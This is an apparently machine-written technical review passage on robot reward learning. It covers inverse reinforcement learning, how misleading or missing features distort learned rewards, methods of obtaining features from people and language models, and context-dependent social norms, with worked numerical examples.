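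In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. If positions in front of the mouth are positive and those behind it are negative, the spoon's position almost always equalled its distance from the mouth in these attempts. The network learned to reward a lower position instead of a shorter distance. With a weight of −1 per centimetre on position, the spoon scores 0 at the mouth and +10 ten centimetres behind it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The spoon's position was relevant to feeding, but the network had seen too few examples from behind to learn how it mattered.

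The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data, so even a small weight led to a high score. A weight that does no harm among the recorded attempts can therefore dominate once a robot optimizes for the score.

When Tien and colleagues removed features that weren't part of the true reward, the reaching arm improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help with feeding, where the reward needed the misleading feature. Accuracy on new comparisons was also a poor predictor of the resulting behaviour. In tests with inconsistent preferences, some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data that reached 98.5 per cent. A good test of the hall robot's weights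 would therefore use a hall where the column, the doorway and the other walker point to different sides.

Tien and colleagues picked tasks in which the problem occurs, so their results don't show how common it is. They also used neural networks, which can combine features in many ways that a short weighted sum can't. But both mistakes described above could also occur with a weighted sum.

Reward models for language models have the same problem with the length and style of answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward should stay the same when only such irrelevant properties change. A designer can apply this test to the hall without new demonstrations. Rotating the whole building and everyone in it should not change the norm reward. Of the three features, only the grid coordinates fail this test.

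The test requires someone to know what is irrelevant. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a pole-balancing experiment in which 4 inputs described the pole and its cart, while 8 others revealed the best action during training but became noise afterwards. A program given only the first 4 inputs still performed well after the change, which is unsurprising because the researchers had already removed the misleading inputs by hand.

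The method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gets this knowledge from the teacher, who gives a reason along with each preference. If the teacher says "this route, because it left her more room", the learner can rule out the column number, which it couldn't do from "this route" alone. In simulated robot tasks with misleading background colours, the method's accuracy was still 79.3 per cent for pushing an object and 90.0 per cent for a version with a wall. These figures are more informative than the accuracies in the table above because the test scenes differed from the training scenes. However, they measure how well the method predicts rewards, and a robot that maximizes such a reward might find situations that neither set of scenes contained.

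### Missing features

Removing features carries the opposite risk. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward learner in a version of the feeding task where the learned reward had led to success 97.3 per cent of the time. Success fell to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same restricted view, succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so the robot didn't need to see the food to feed someone. Without seeing the food, though, the reward learner had no way to find out that spilling it was bad.

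A robot would ideally notice that a feature is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot ask how well its best explanation fits. They add a factor β to the maximum-entropy formula for the probability of a route:

P(r | θ, β) ∝ exp(β θ·n(r))

Here β measures how closely the person's choices follow the weights. At β = 0, all routes are equally probable, and at a very high β the person nearly always takes the best one. Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights θ, and they keep θ at length 1 because scaling up the weights would have the same effect on behaviour as raising β. If β has to be low for any θ to explain what the person did, the robot probably lacks a feature.

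Suppose a hospital robot knows only two features, steps on the left and steps taken. A nurse can choose among three routes:

| Route | Steps on the left | Steps taken | Passes sleeping patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| K | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| M | 4 | 12 | No |

The nurse takes route M to avoid waking anyone. The robot considers three explanations: she minds only the left side, only the length, or both equally. It also considers two values of β, 0 and 1, and starts with all six combinations equally probable. With β = 1, the probability of route M is below 2 per cent under every explanation. With β = 0, it is one third. After seeing M, the robot assigns a probability of 96 per cent to β = 0, while the three explanations remain about equally probable. It has rightly learned almost nothing about the weights, and it has good reason to ask the nurse what she was doing. If she had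 taken J, the robot would have assigned 65 per cent to β = 1.

Bobu and colleagues give a similar example with a robot arm that carries cups to a table. The arm's features were the efficiency of the movement and the distances from the table and from a laptop. When a simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from a person's body, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β. When a real person gave a slightly shaky demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot found the right weights with a moderately high β. Some imprecision therefore doesn't necessarily push β low enough to serve as a warning. When β is that low, they suggest that the robot could stop and ask, or ignore a correction that it can't explain.

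The method can't detect a missing feature that coincides with a known one. If all the sleeping patients were on the left side, the nurse would keep right, and the robot would infer with high confidence that she dislikes the left side itself. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong features and treat the rest as noise. They expect this to happen more often as the robot considers a wider range of explanations, and they think the only remedy is much more human input. Their experiments covered only motion planning with few features.

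### Roles in place of particular people and things

The feature "an oncoming walker is on the right" refers to a role that anyone walking towards the robot can fill, whereas the landmark-based features in the courtyard games were tied to particular players. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) write whole sets of norms in terms of roles. Their norms for a store refer to a buyer, goods and a place to pay, and require the buyer to take the goods and then pay at the right place. A robot can check the order only if it keeps a record of earlier steps. A separate list, the *grounding*, gives who or what fills each role in a particular place.

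Tomic and colleagues tested this in a simulated store with 13 items, where a robot called Robby was the buyer and a battery was the goods. They cut Robby's full sensor readings from 162 numbers to 39 by describing only the things that filled a role and recording everything else merely as present. Robby learned near-optimal behaviour in almost all of ten training runs with the shorter list, but only one run succeeded with the full list.

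They then changed the grounding so that a drill counted as the goods, and Robby fetched the drill and paid for it without further training. They also used what Robby had learned to control a slower robot in a larger factory yard, where "goods" meant a box on a conveyor belt and "paying" meant leaving it at the hatch of a container. This robot delivered the box in most trials. Robots trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in four million steps.

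The robot carried a policy from the store to the yard, the same form of storage that failed in the L-shaped hall. The policy worked here because its inputs and actions referred to roles. Good features can therefore explain much of the transfer that one might credit to the weights. The experiment shows less about norms, because the researchers wrote the norms and decided that leaving a box at a hatch counts as paying. The robot carried over a pattern of fetching one thing and taking it to another. In an unfamiliar building, a robot would first have to work out who is a customer and what is for sale, and if it got either wrong, even perfect norms would produce the wrong behaviour.

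### Where the requirements conflict

Adding features makes it less likely that one is missing, but the learner then needs more data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a reward that depends on yes-or-no attributes and on pairs of them. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, for 55 features in all. Under Abbeel and Ng's formula, with the same settings as before, going from 10 features to 55 raises the number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee from about 48,000 to about 339,000. Learners also need more data in practice as features are added. *Causal Rubrics* assumes in its analysis that only a few of the features matter, and it adds artificial training examples to help separate them from the misleading ones.

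Choosing a short list automatically is difficult. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) selects a few features from a large set of candidates by their correlations, to reduce the effects of noise and accidental patterns. But in the original three-column hall, "in column 1" and "left of the doorway" have the same value at every step, so no statistical method can choose between them from those walks. A rule that favours short lists might well keep the column and drop the doorway.

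Designers of robots for crowded places have often chosen a few features by hand. *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) compares its method with two inverse reinforcement learning methods that use five features. Three depend on the robot's distance and direction from each person and cover the areas in front, behind and to the side. The other two are the distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle. All five are relative, so a robot can compute them in any building where it can detect people and obstacles. However, they may not be expressive enough. If the side feature has the same value on a person's left and right, no weights on these five features can represent a norm of passing on the right.

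Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, objected that researchers typically chose such features ad hoc, without checking how much the choice affected the robot's task. They compared several feature sets under two learning algorithms in large-scale crowd simulations, using objective and subjective measures. Testing with two algorithms is sensible because a good feature set can look bad when a weak algorithm learns the weights. The results from simulated crowds are less certain, since features may score better if they resemble the rules that determine how the simulated people move.

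A single well-chosen feature can sometimes capture a combination of conditions that a network fails to learn. In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, a good scratch had to touch the right spot, far enough from the previous point of contact, without too much force. The network received all the information it needed to check these conditions, but it didn't learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network, error-free preferences and no irrelevant features. When the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly, performance rose sharply. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) suggests a general reason why networks don't find such features by themselves: demonstrations meant to teach a robot the reward are poorly suited to teaching it the features.

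## Where do the features come from?

If a learner learns features poorly from demonstrations, it needs another source for the list φ(s). For a long time, designers supplied the list. Abbeel and Ng chose their highway features themselves, and Ziebart and colleagues did the same for roads. Later methods build features from simpler ones, learn them from people, or get them from a language model.

### Written by hand

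Even a simple-sounding feature involves many decisions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* includes one for a robot arm that carries a cup near a person. If the cup is x metres to the person's side and y metres in front, the feature is

φ = max(0.3 − √(x² + (y/3)²), 0)

The feature's value is positive up to 30 centimetres to the side of the person and 90 centimetres in front. At 60 centimetres, it is 0.1 in front and 0 to the side. A designer has to choose the reach, the shape and the factor of 3 before anyone learns a weight. The formula gives the same values behind the person as in front, which hardly matters for an arm on a table but might for a robot in a corridor.

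Hand-written features need no training data, and anyone can read them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that they give structure to the reward but require more engineering work. The survey treats an incomplete feature list as a separate problem, in which the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward.

### Built from simpler features

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated part of the designer's work. Their algorithm starts with a large collection of simple component features and uses a logical "and" to join those relevant to the expert's behaviour. Suppose the components include "a walker is alongside" and "that walker is on my right". Neither alone captures the norm of passing on the right, but a feature that is 1 only when both are true does. A program can't try every combination,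 because even ten yes-or-no components give 59,049 possibilities if each can be required, ruled out or ignored.

Levine and colleagues state that, with the constructed features, the reward can transfer to any environment where the components are well defined. They demonstrated the learned driving policies on a stretch of highway that was not in the training data. This is a fairly mild change, since lanes and cars mean the same thing on both stretches. *Inducing Structure* points out that the method doesn't suit continuous states and that someone still has to write the components. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011), the reward is a smooth nonlinear function of the features, and the algorithm also estimates each feature's relevance.

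### Taught one at a time

A person who can't write a formula for "too close to the laptop" can still show a robot what it means. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* does this as follows:

1. The teacher moves the robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. The feature must fall all the way. This movement is a *feature trace*.
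2. The program pairs each state in the trace with every later one. The earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one set of experiments, gives 465 such pairs.
3. The program also pairs the starting states of different traces with each other, and does the same with the end states. The two states in each of these pairs should have equal values.
4. A neural network learns a function φ that fits all the pairs. The probability that s has a higher value than s′ is exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))). It should be close to 1 for the ordered pairs and one half for the equal ones.
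5. After teaching all the features this way, the teacher gives a few demonstrations, and maximum-entropy IRL finds the weights.

The teacher never has to assign a number to closeness. If the robot already has some features, it can ask for traces only when a low β, as in the nurse example, indicates that those features can't explain a person's correction.

The researchers taught a real robot arm six features and checked each at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach the distances from the table and the laptop. A feature for passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. The network also confused positions with orientations because the two were correlated, so the researchers had to train on one or the other alone, which meant a person still decided part of what was relevant.

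They then compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward directly from the raw state, using at least as much recorded data. When one feature was missing from the robot's list, teaching that feature with traces gave a more accurate reward than the network did at every amount of data. This was true even when twelve novices taught the feature in a simulator and the network learned from experts' demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn all its features, the method did better than the network with expert traces on rewards with two or three features, but it had no reliable advantage with the novices' traces, probably because the errors in several features added up. The simulator may have contributed to these errors, as several novices said they knew what to show but found it hard to do with a mouse.

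### Learned from judgements of similarity

Feature traces require a teacher who can name the feature. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead shows people three movements and asks which two are most alike. In the hall, someone might see two routes that go around a stranger on opposite sides and one that brushes past. If they pair the first two, the distance from the stranger probably matters more to them than which side the route takes.

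A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. For two similar movements A and P and the odd one out N, training reduces

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. If A is 3 from P but only 2 from N, and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It reaches 0 once A is closer to P than to N by at least 1. A second network then learns each person's reward from the lists.

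The main alternative is to learn features from many tasks at once. In its simplest form, every task or person i has separate weights but shares the same features:

Rᵢ(s) = θᵢ·φ(s)

A feature that helps explain many people's choices should then end up in φ. Bobu and colleagues tested a neural-network version with 10 or 50 simulated people, whose reward networks shared their first layers. They gave it as many preference answers as their own method got similarity answers, between 100 and 1,000 in total.

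In a small grid world, the true features were easiest to recover from the representation learned from similarity judgements. The network shared by 10 people was second best among the methods that learned from people, but the one shared by 50 did worse than an untrained network with random weights. With at most 1,000 answers split among 50 people, there were no more than 20 per person, which is little evidence about any one reward. With a simulated robot arm, similarity judgements also gave the best results once there were enough of them, but 100 were too few to beat the random network.

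The simulated judgements were unusually informative because a program computed the four true features of each movement and picked the two movements whose features were closest. Every answer therefore depended on exactly the right features and contained no mistakes. In a study with ten people, the representation was still about twice as good as a random one at predicting the true features, but it helped much less with learning rewards than in simulation. It worked about equally well for a person whose judgements the researchers had left out of training. However, the researchers had told participants beforehand which two features mattered, and some found it hard to judge similarity when both changed.

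### Proposed by a language model

People bring a great deal of background knowledge to a demonstration. Someone who sees a robot detour around a stove will think of the stove before the ball in the corner. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, get this knowledge from a language model. Their method, ALGAE, works as follows:

1. The robot computes the best route under its current features and weights.
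2. The language model receives this route, the person's demonstration and a description of the scene. It names one feature that explains the difference.
3. The model writes code that computes the feature, and the program adds it to the list.
4. Maximum-entropy IRL finds new weights from the demonstrations.
5. If the robot's new best route is still too different from the demonstration, the process starts again.

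Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE after moving either the goal or the relevant object. They compared it with a learner that used the raw state, a language model that proposed all the features at once, and another that also set their weights. The results below are for moved objects, scored from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best.

| Task | ALGAE | Model lists all features | Model also sets weights | Raw state | Random route |
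|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: avoid the stove | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Grid: avoid lava | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Grid: go to water | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Arm: keep the cup away from a laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Arm: keep the cup low | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Arm: keep the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
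| Arm: keep away from a person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The raw-state learner did about as well as chance, which is strong evidence that it had learned the wrong things from the demonstrations. When the language model had to list all the features without seeing a contrast, it included many irrelevant ones. The task most like a social norm was keeping away from a person. When the object moved in that task, ALGAE tied with the model that wrote the whole reward, and when the goal moved, it scored 0.66 to that model's 0.67. So Peng and colleagues aren't quite right that ALGAE did best on every feature.

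In the step 5 test, the program also had help that a real robot wouldn't have, because it compared routes by their true features. The prompts for the grids and the arm asked for features based on the robot's position relative to objects and gave distances as examples. Distances don't distinguish left from right, so a model that used only distances would never propose the feature needed for passing on the right.

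Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, object that ALGAE started with all but one or two of the true features. In their method, which starts with none, a model that reads text and images writes the whole feature list from a task description, the simulator's code and pictures of a demonstration. IRL sets the weights. The model then receives the feature counts of the robot and the demonstrator and revises the list.

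This division of labour seems to suit language models. About 80 per cent of the model's first feature programs ran, compared with less than half of the programs from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the entire reward. Chen and colleagues got better results than Eureka on eight of nine simulated robot tasks. On the task of making a four-legged "ant" run, their method scored 8.49, Eureka 6.88 and IRL without the model's features 0.88. All of these results are the best of three runs, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run would go.

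Chen and colleagues also tested the ant with its sensor readings reordered, with reduced gravity, and on running backwards. They report 41.3 per cent better generalization than Eureka on average, but that includes the unchanged ant. The average improvement for the three changed versions alone is 47 per cent. Running backwards needs its own demonstration, so that version tests whether the method can learn new tasks more than it tests whether features from an old task still work.

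Comparing feature counts can also fail to show that a feature is missing from the list. In the nurse example, the robot could match her counts for both listed features while walking past the sleeping patients, and the comparison would not show that the list is incomplete.

### Marking what matters

A language model can also leave the features to a neural network and only tell it what to ignore. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for robots that copy actions. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, in which the model guesses a person's hidden preference from a change in their behaviour and can ask them when it is unsure.

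Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply the idea to rewards. For an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant part at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

total loss = IRL loss + λ · Σ |r(s with noise in part j) − r(s)|

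The sum runs over the irrelevant parts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments use noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward were a weighted sum of these parts, this noise would make the average penalty for each irrelevant part half the size of its weight. The penalty therefore pushes those weights towards zero, but strong evidence from demonstrations can still keep a weight away from zero if the language model wrongly marked its part as irrelevant.

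Hwang and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that hands over a mug. The state consisted of 19 numbers. Simulated people could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 242 different preferences. A network that received only the instruction needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that also received marks showing which parts of the state were relevant. Deleting the irrelevant parts worked when the marks were perfect but did poorly when a language model supplied them.

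With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant part, but 21 per cent of what it marked was irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", the irrelevant share rose to 47 per cent. Using a second model to work out what the person meant, by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, cut that share to 30 per cent, and the marks still covered about nine tenths of the relevant parts. On a real robot arm, the learned rewards led to better choices among recorded movements than the network without marks did.

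Marks can rule out irrelevant objects, but they don't determine how the relevant ones are related. To learn to pass people on the right, a robot needs to know its own position and theirs. But it could still use its own position to learn "avoid column 1", the rule that failed when the hall ran south.

### Named features and learned features

The methods ask for different kinds of work from people, and their tests changed different things.

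| Source of features | What people provided | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | About 10 traces per feature, then 1 to 3 demonstrations | Start and goal; in one test, the laptop's position |
| Similarity judgements | 100 answers from each of 10 people, then 70 preferences per person | The person |
| Many tasks with shared features | 100 to 1,000 preferences, all simulated | The preference |
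| ALGAE | A task description and, on a real robot, 3 demonstrations per task | Goal or object positions |
| ELEMENTAL | A task description and 5 demonstrations, recorded from trained programs | Sensors, gravity or the task |
| Masked IRL | Instructions with about 5 to 10 demonstrations per preference | Object positions and the preference |

When a language model writes a feature as code, an engineer can read it, check whether it measures metres or grid squares, and reuse it with other weights. The numbers in a similarity-based representation are unlabelled, so an engineer can't read off what each one measures. In the study with ten people, Bobu and colleagues suspected that the network had combined the distances from the table and the laptop into one feature, because it did slightly better for people who cared about both. Such a feature would mean something different in a room where the laptop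 is not on the table.

A feature's name doesn't guarantee what it computes, either. A network trained on traces is named for what the teacher had in mind, but it may compute something else in states the traces never reached. Even readable code can describe where experts usually go without capturing why. This matters for methods like *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a reward program until it fits expert behaviour. *GRACE* reports accurate rewards and reusable code across several tasks, and an engineer can at least inspect the program for such mistakes.

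In principle, a network that reads the raw state can use any feature the state records, so it should fit the demonstrations at least as well as a short list of features does. The direct comparisons suggest that the network often loses this advantage when objects move or demonstrations are few. But the novices' traces show that a list of poor features may be no better than the network.

Much of this evidence comes from variations on one scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup or mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The experiments on feature traces, similarity judgements, ALGAE and Masked IRL all used it. Nearly all the true features were distances or angles, which are easy to trace by hand and for a language model to name. Features such as whose turn it is to go through a door are harder to trace, because there may be no gradual path from high to low. None of these experiments compared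 a language model's features with those taught by people through traces or similarity judgements on the same task.

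## What if a feature matters more in one context than in another?

A robot arm can pass freely over a cold stove, but it should keep some distance when the stove is warm and stay well away when it is on high. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses this example to introduce a problem that remains even when the features are good. Distance from the stove is easy to measure and means the same thing in every kitchen, but no single weight on it is right for both a hot stove and a cold one.

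Suppose a robot can cross the kitchen by a short route of 6 steps, two of them beside the stove, or by a long route of 9 steps that avoids it. Each step lowers a route's score by 1 point. People take the short route whenever the stove is cold and the long one whenever it is hot. If a maximum-entropy learner is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of walk and can give steps beside the stove only one weight, it learns a weight of −1.5. Both routes then score −9, so the model predicts that half of all people take the short route, whether the stove is hot or cold. This matches the average across all walks, but a robot that chose routes with these probabilities would pass close to a hot stove half the time.

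### Changing the weights or changing the features

One solution is to let the weights depend on the context c:

R(s, c) = θ(c)·φ(s)

If a step beside the stove has a weight of 0 when the stove is cold and −4 when it is hot, the short route scores −6 with a cold stove and −14 with a hot one. The long route scores −9 in both cases.

The other solution keeps the weights fixed and lets the context reshape the features:

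R(s) = θ·φ′(s), where φ′ᵢ(s) depends on φᵢ(s) and on the rest of the state

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call φ′ᵢ a *calibrated feature*. If this feature is 0 for every step when the stove is cold and 1 for a step beside the stove when it is hot, a fixed weight of −4 gives the same scores as before. Any reward whose weights change with context can be rewritten this way with fixed weights, as long as the state records the context.

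The two forms differ in what a learner can reuse. Suppose there are three features and the stove has eight settings. A learner with a separate list of weights for each setting must learn 24 numbers, and if it has seen only four of the settings, it has no weights for the others. If the owner starts to care more about speed, all eight lists have to change. With calibrated features, three weights represent the owner's priorities and the reshaping represents the effect of heat, so the learner can keep the reshaping and learn three new weights. Context-dependent weights allow a different kind of reuse if the learner stores each norm as a separate unit. In a new context, it can keep the norms it already knows and learn only how strongly each one applies.

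In a simpler version, the context only determines whether each feature is relevant to a task. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) this way. That would be enough for a stove that is either on or off, but not for one that warms up gradually.

### A separate reward for each norm

Most norms don't apply most of the time. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, used this to reduce the computation needed for planning. They wrote the norms and penalties by hand and computed a separate policy for every set of norms that could be active together. At each step, the agent checks which norms are active and follows the policy for that set.

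When the researchers put all the norms into one model, computing time grew exponentially with the number of norms, and their computer could not handle more than 20. With separate policies, the time grew polynomially, as long as only a few norms could be active at once.

The drawback is that each policy leaves out norms that are not yet active. In one traffic example, the agent drove towards a highway whose direction rule was missing from its current policy, and it had to loop back to another highway. Two policies can also send an agent back and forth between the same two states forever. The program checks for repeated moves and, if it finds them, switches to a policy computed for all the norms involved. In 50 random trials, the modular agent collected somewhat less reward than an agent that planned with every norm. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues thought such loops might be the reason.

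Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, replaced the handwritten penalties with learned ones. Each norm k has its own weighted reward, Rₖ(s) = θₖ·φ(s), and R₀ is the task reward. A neural network receives the state and the context and gives each reward an *activation score* aₖ(s, c). The scores are never negative and add up to 1. The reward at that moment is

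R(s, c) = Σₖ aₖ(s, c) · Rₖ(s)

In one variant, the agent follows only the reward with the highest score. Since the scores add up to 1, a norm can gain influence only if the task or another norm loses some.

The program learns the weights and the scores together, by looking for the combination that makes the expert's actions most probable. As in Bayesian IRL, it assumes that the expert chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. The likelihood of a demonstration also includes the probabilities of the starting state, the transitions and the contexts, but the program can ignore these because they don't depend on the weights or the scores.

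In the kitchen, let the task reward be −1 per step and the stove norm −4 per step beside the stove, and let both scores start at one half. The short route is worth −6 to the task and −8 to the norm, and the long route is worth −9 and 0. The averages are −7 and −4.5, so the model expects people to take the long route 92 per cent of the time. After each walk, the program works out how much better the chosen route was than the model's average prediction, separately for each reward:

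| Observation | Advantage for the task | Advantage for the stove norm | Effect on the stove norm's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold stove, short route | +2.77 | −7.39 | Falls for cold stoves |
| Hot stove, long route | −0.23 | +0.61 | Rises for hot stoves |

The learner also uses the same walks to update the weights. The gradient for a norm's weights is the difference between observed and expected behaviour, as in maximum-entropy IRL, multiplied by the norm's score. Once the stove norm has a score near 0 on cold days, walks past a cold stove hardly change its weights, so the learner retains the norm between hot days.

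Learning a norm's score and its weights at the same time adds an ambiguity, because only their product affects behaviour in any one context. A learner trained in only one context can't distinguish a weak norm that fully applies from a strong one that half applies.

### The waiter and the supply car

Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. Guests begin to want drinks or snacks at random times. The waiter should go to the nearest guest who wants something and otherwise avoid disturbing anyone. In the second, a slow supply car follows a marathon runner along a track 40 units long. If the runner stops for a break at a supply point, the car should get there within the four time steps the break lasts, but it should stay away if the runner passes through.

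A program generated 500 expert demonstrations for each simulation. At first the learned waiter also approached guests who wanted nothing, but its behaviour eventually matched the expert's. The learned car eventually helped as often as the expert did, and its rate of needless visits rose early in training and then fell to a fairly low level.

Guo and colleagues compared this context-sensitive method with three IRL methods that don't treat the context separately. With a single guest, all four methods learned to help every time. With a single supply point, maximum-entropy IRL and a maximum-likelihood method did not learn to stay away when the runner needed nothing, but the context-sensitive method never made this mistake. With five guests or supply points, those two methods took too long to run, so the only remaining comparison was with Bayesian IRL. It worked well enough at the party, but in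 the marathon it helped less often and did not learn to distinguish a runner who needed the car from one who didn't.

The context-sensitive method saves computation by keeping the context out of the state. With five guests who each either want something or don't, there are 2⁵ = 32 contexts, and combining them with the 225 squares gives 7,200 states. The work in each round of planning grows with the square of the number of states. If the waiter instead has 11 separate rewards, one for the kitchen and two for each guest, it plans 11 times with 225 states, which takes about a ninetieth of the work. In the experiments, the context-sensitive method's running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of the other methods grew exponentially, although Bayesian IRL was still faster than the context-sensitive method at the sizes tested.

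These simulations varied who needed help and when, but they give little evidence about new places because each guest and each supply point had its own feature. A guest who arrived late would have no weight, just as a third player would have had none in the courtyard games.

### What the waiter cannot foresee

Guo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't affect the context. Their learner observes the context at each step but never predicts it. This is reasonable for a self-driving car when the context is the weather. But a kitchen robot that can turn off the stove would assign no benefit to doing so, because its plans contain no link between the switch and the stove norm. Serving a drink at a real party also changes the context, since the guest no longer wants one.

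A second difficulty is that Guo and colleagues combine the norms in two ways. In their definition, the agent plans with the blended reward. Their learning formulas instead blend values computed separately for each norm, as if that norm alone would determine everything the agent does next. The two methods can lead to different choices.

Suppose two guests want drinks, and the norm for serving each guest has a score of one half. The waiter can enter a passage that forks, with a guest at the end of each branch, but has time to visit only one of them. Serving a guest this way is worth 10 to that guest's norm and nothing to the other's. The waiter can instead leave the drinks on a side table, which is worth 6 to each norm.

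| First move | Value for guest 1's norm alone | Value for guest 2's norm alone | Average of the two | Value when planning with the blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the passage | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Go to the side table | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average of the separate values favours the passage, because each norm's plan has the waiter turn towards that norm's guest at the fork. The waiter can turn only one way, so the passage is really worth 5. Planning with the blended reward avoids this mistake, but the waiter needs a new plan for each new mixture of scores, which loses some of the saving in computation. Neither approach allows for a guest who is about to change their mind, or for a burner that will be hot in half a minute.

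### Asking about one feature at a time

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues change the features instead. They argue that a hot stove changes how much the distance from it matters for safety, but not how much a person values safety relative to speed. They therefore learn the effect of context separately, with a small neural network for each feature. Each network receives the original feature and the whole state, and has to learn which parts of the state matter. Some earlier methods needed a label that identified the context.

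The robot shows the teacher two states, names one feature, and asks in which state the arm respects that feature better. If the feature is distance from a laptop, holding an empty mug close to the laptop might be better than holding a full one close. The teacher can also answer that the two states are equal. For example, if the stove is off in both states, the arm respects distance from the stove equally well wherever it is.

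An ordinary preference question can't isolate this information. Someone who prefers a state where the arm is far from the stove may be worried about heat, or may like where the arm is relative to the laptop. The special question avoids these trade-offs, so a person in a hurry and a cautious person can both answer that distance from a cold stove makes no difference.

The network uses the same probability formula as the method that learned features from traces, with the same target of one half for equal pairs. The formula penalizes departures from that target only weakly. When the values of the two states differ by 1, the largest possible difference on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 0.81, compared with a minimum of 0.69. In their experiments, the researchers multiplied the loss on these answers by 10. After this first stage, answers to ordinary preference questions determine the weights θ.

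The stove feature that the researchers gave their simulated teachers illustrates what the network has to learn. Let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both scaled from 0 to 1. When the stove is off, the calibrated feature is always 1. Otherwise it is

φ′ = (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

| Heat | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
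|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

A heat-dependent weight on distance alone could not produce this pattern, because changing the heat would scale all differences between distances by the same factor. Here, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 gains 0.81 beside a barely warm stove and nothing beside one at half heat. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.13 beside the barely warm stove and 0.74 beside the one at half heat.

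### Three simulated tasks and twelve people

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. A state consisted of 23 numbers, and each task had three features, such as the height above the table or the distance from a person. The researchers compared their method with networks that learned the rewards of 10, 25 or 50 people at once through a shared representation, and with a network trained on one person's reward. They measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two states a new simulated person would prefer.

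When context affected only one feature, the calibrated features gave more accurate rewards than every alternative. The advantage reached 15 per cent when the learner could ask only 5 to 10 preference questions about the new person. When context affected all three features, the calibrated features still did best, but by a smaller margin.

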